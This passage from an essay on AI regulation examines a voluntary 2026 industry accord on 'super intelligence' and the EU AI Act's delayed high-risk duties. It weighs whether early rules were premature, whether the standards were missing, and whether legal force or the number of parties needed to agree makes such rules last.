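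The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them. But the signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is reported as calling the Accord "a start" and saying it would not be the only thing the companies ever did.

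Contrary to a simple theory of steady erosion, the companies accepted more commitments while they were competing hard, but they kept control of most of the details. The four layers also send findings to the board rather than the public, so the Accord may produce less usable information than SB 53 does.

### Were the early rules premature?

The industry's best argument is that legislators wrote detailed duties before anyone knew how to meet them. A company that built its own compliance system in 2025 might have had to rebuild it when the standards came out, which a small firm could afford less easily than Google. Early rules can also cover the wrong things. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no specific duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them only after ChatGPT made such models famous.

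The opposing case starts with the people these systems affect. A standards committee's workload does not lessen the harm to someone whom a biased hiring tool rejects in 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) itself warns that failures and biased decisions can ruin lives and deny people essential services. Harmonised standards make compliance easier to prove, but companies can test a system for bias or keep a log without them.

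The EU had already used a reasonable compromise for general-purpose models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. This gave developers time to learn what regulators expected, while the duties already covered new models. If legislators had done the same for high-risk systems, companies would not have faced fines while the standards were unfinished, and products launched in the meantime would not have gained a lasting exemption.

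The missing standards therefore justified some leniency towards companies that were trying to comply, but not an exemption for a hiring tool that lasts as long as its design stays the same.

### Did legal force make the rules last?

Legal force does not guarantee that a rule will last longer than a voluntary one. COSPAR's voluntary policy still requires an organic inventory for polar landers, while the EU's high-risk duties, which are law and carry fines of up to 3% of turnover for most breaches, have not yet applied. The comparison is not fair, because the high-risk duties could cost companies far more than an inventory does.

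Penalties may make a rule more vulnerable to lobbying before it takes effect, because companies have more reason to oppose a duty that could cost them hundreds of millions of euros than one they can ignore. Once the rule applies, the same penalties make companies more likely to follow it.

The number of people who have to agree to a change seems to matter more. Anthropic could rewrite its own policy, and Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature. The Omnibus needed the Commission, the Parliament and the Council, took about eight months, and ended with fewer cuts than the Commission had proposed. The Senate stopped the House's ten-year moratorium. Needing more people to agree makes a law harder to weaken, but also harder to update when the hazard grows.

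Independent drafting has a weaker record. Independent experts finished the code for general-purpose models before the duties began, and those duties survived. The larger standards committee was late, which helped delay the law. Speed may have mattered more than independence, but the two groups' tasks were too different for the comparison to show much.

If important standards are still missing in December 2027, when the high-risk duties are due to apply, companies can repeat the argument that worked in 2026.
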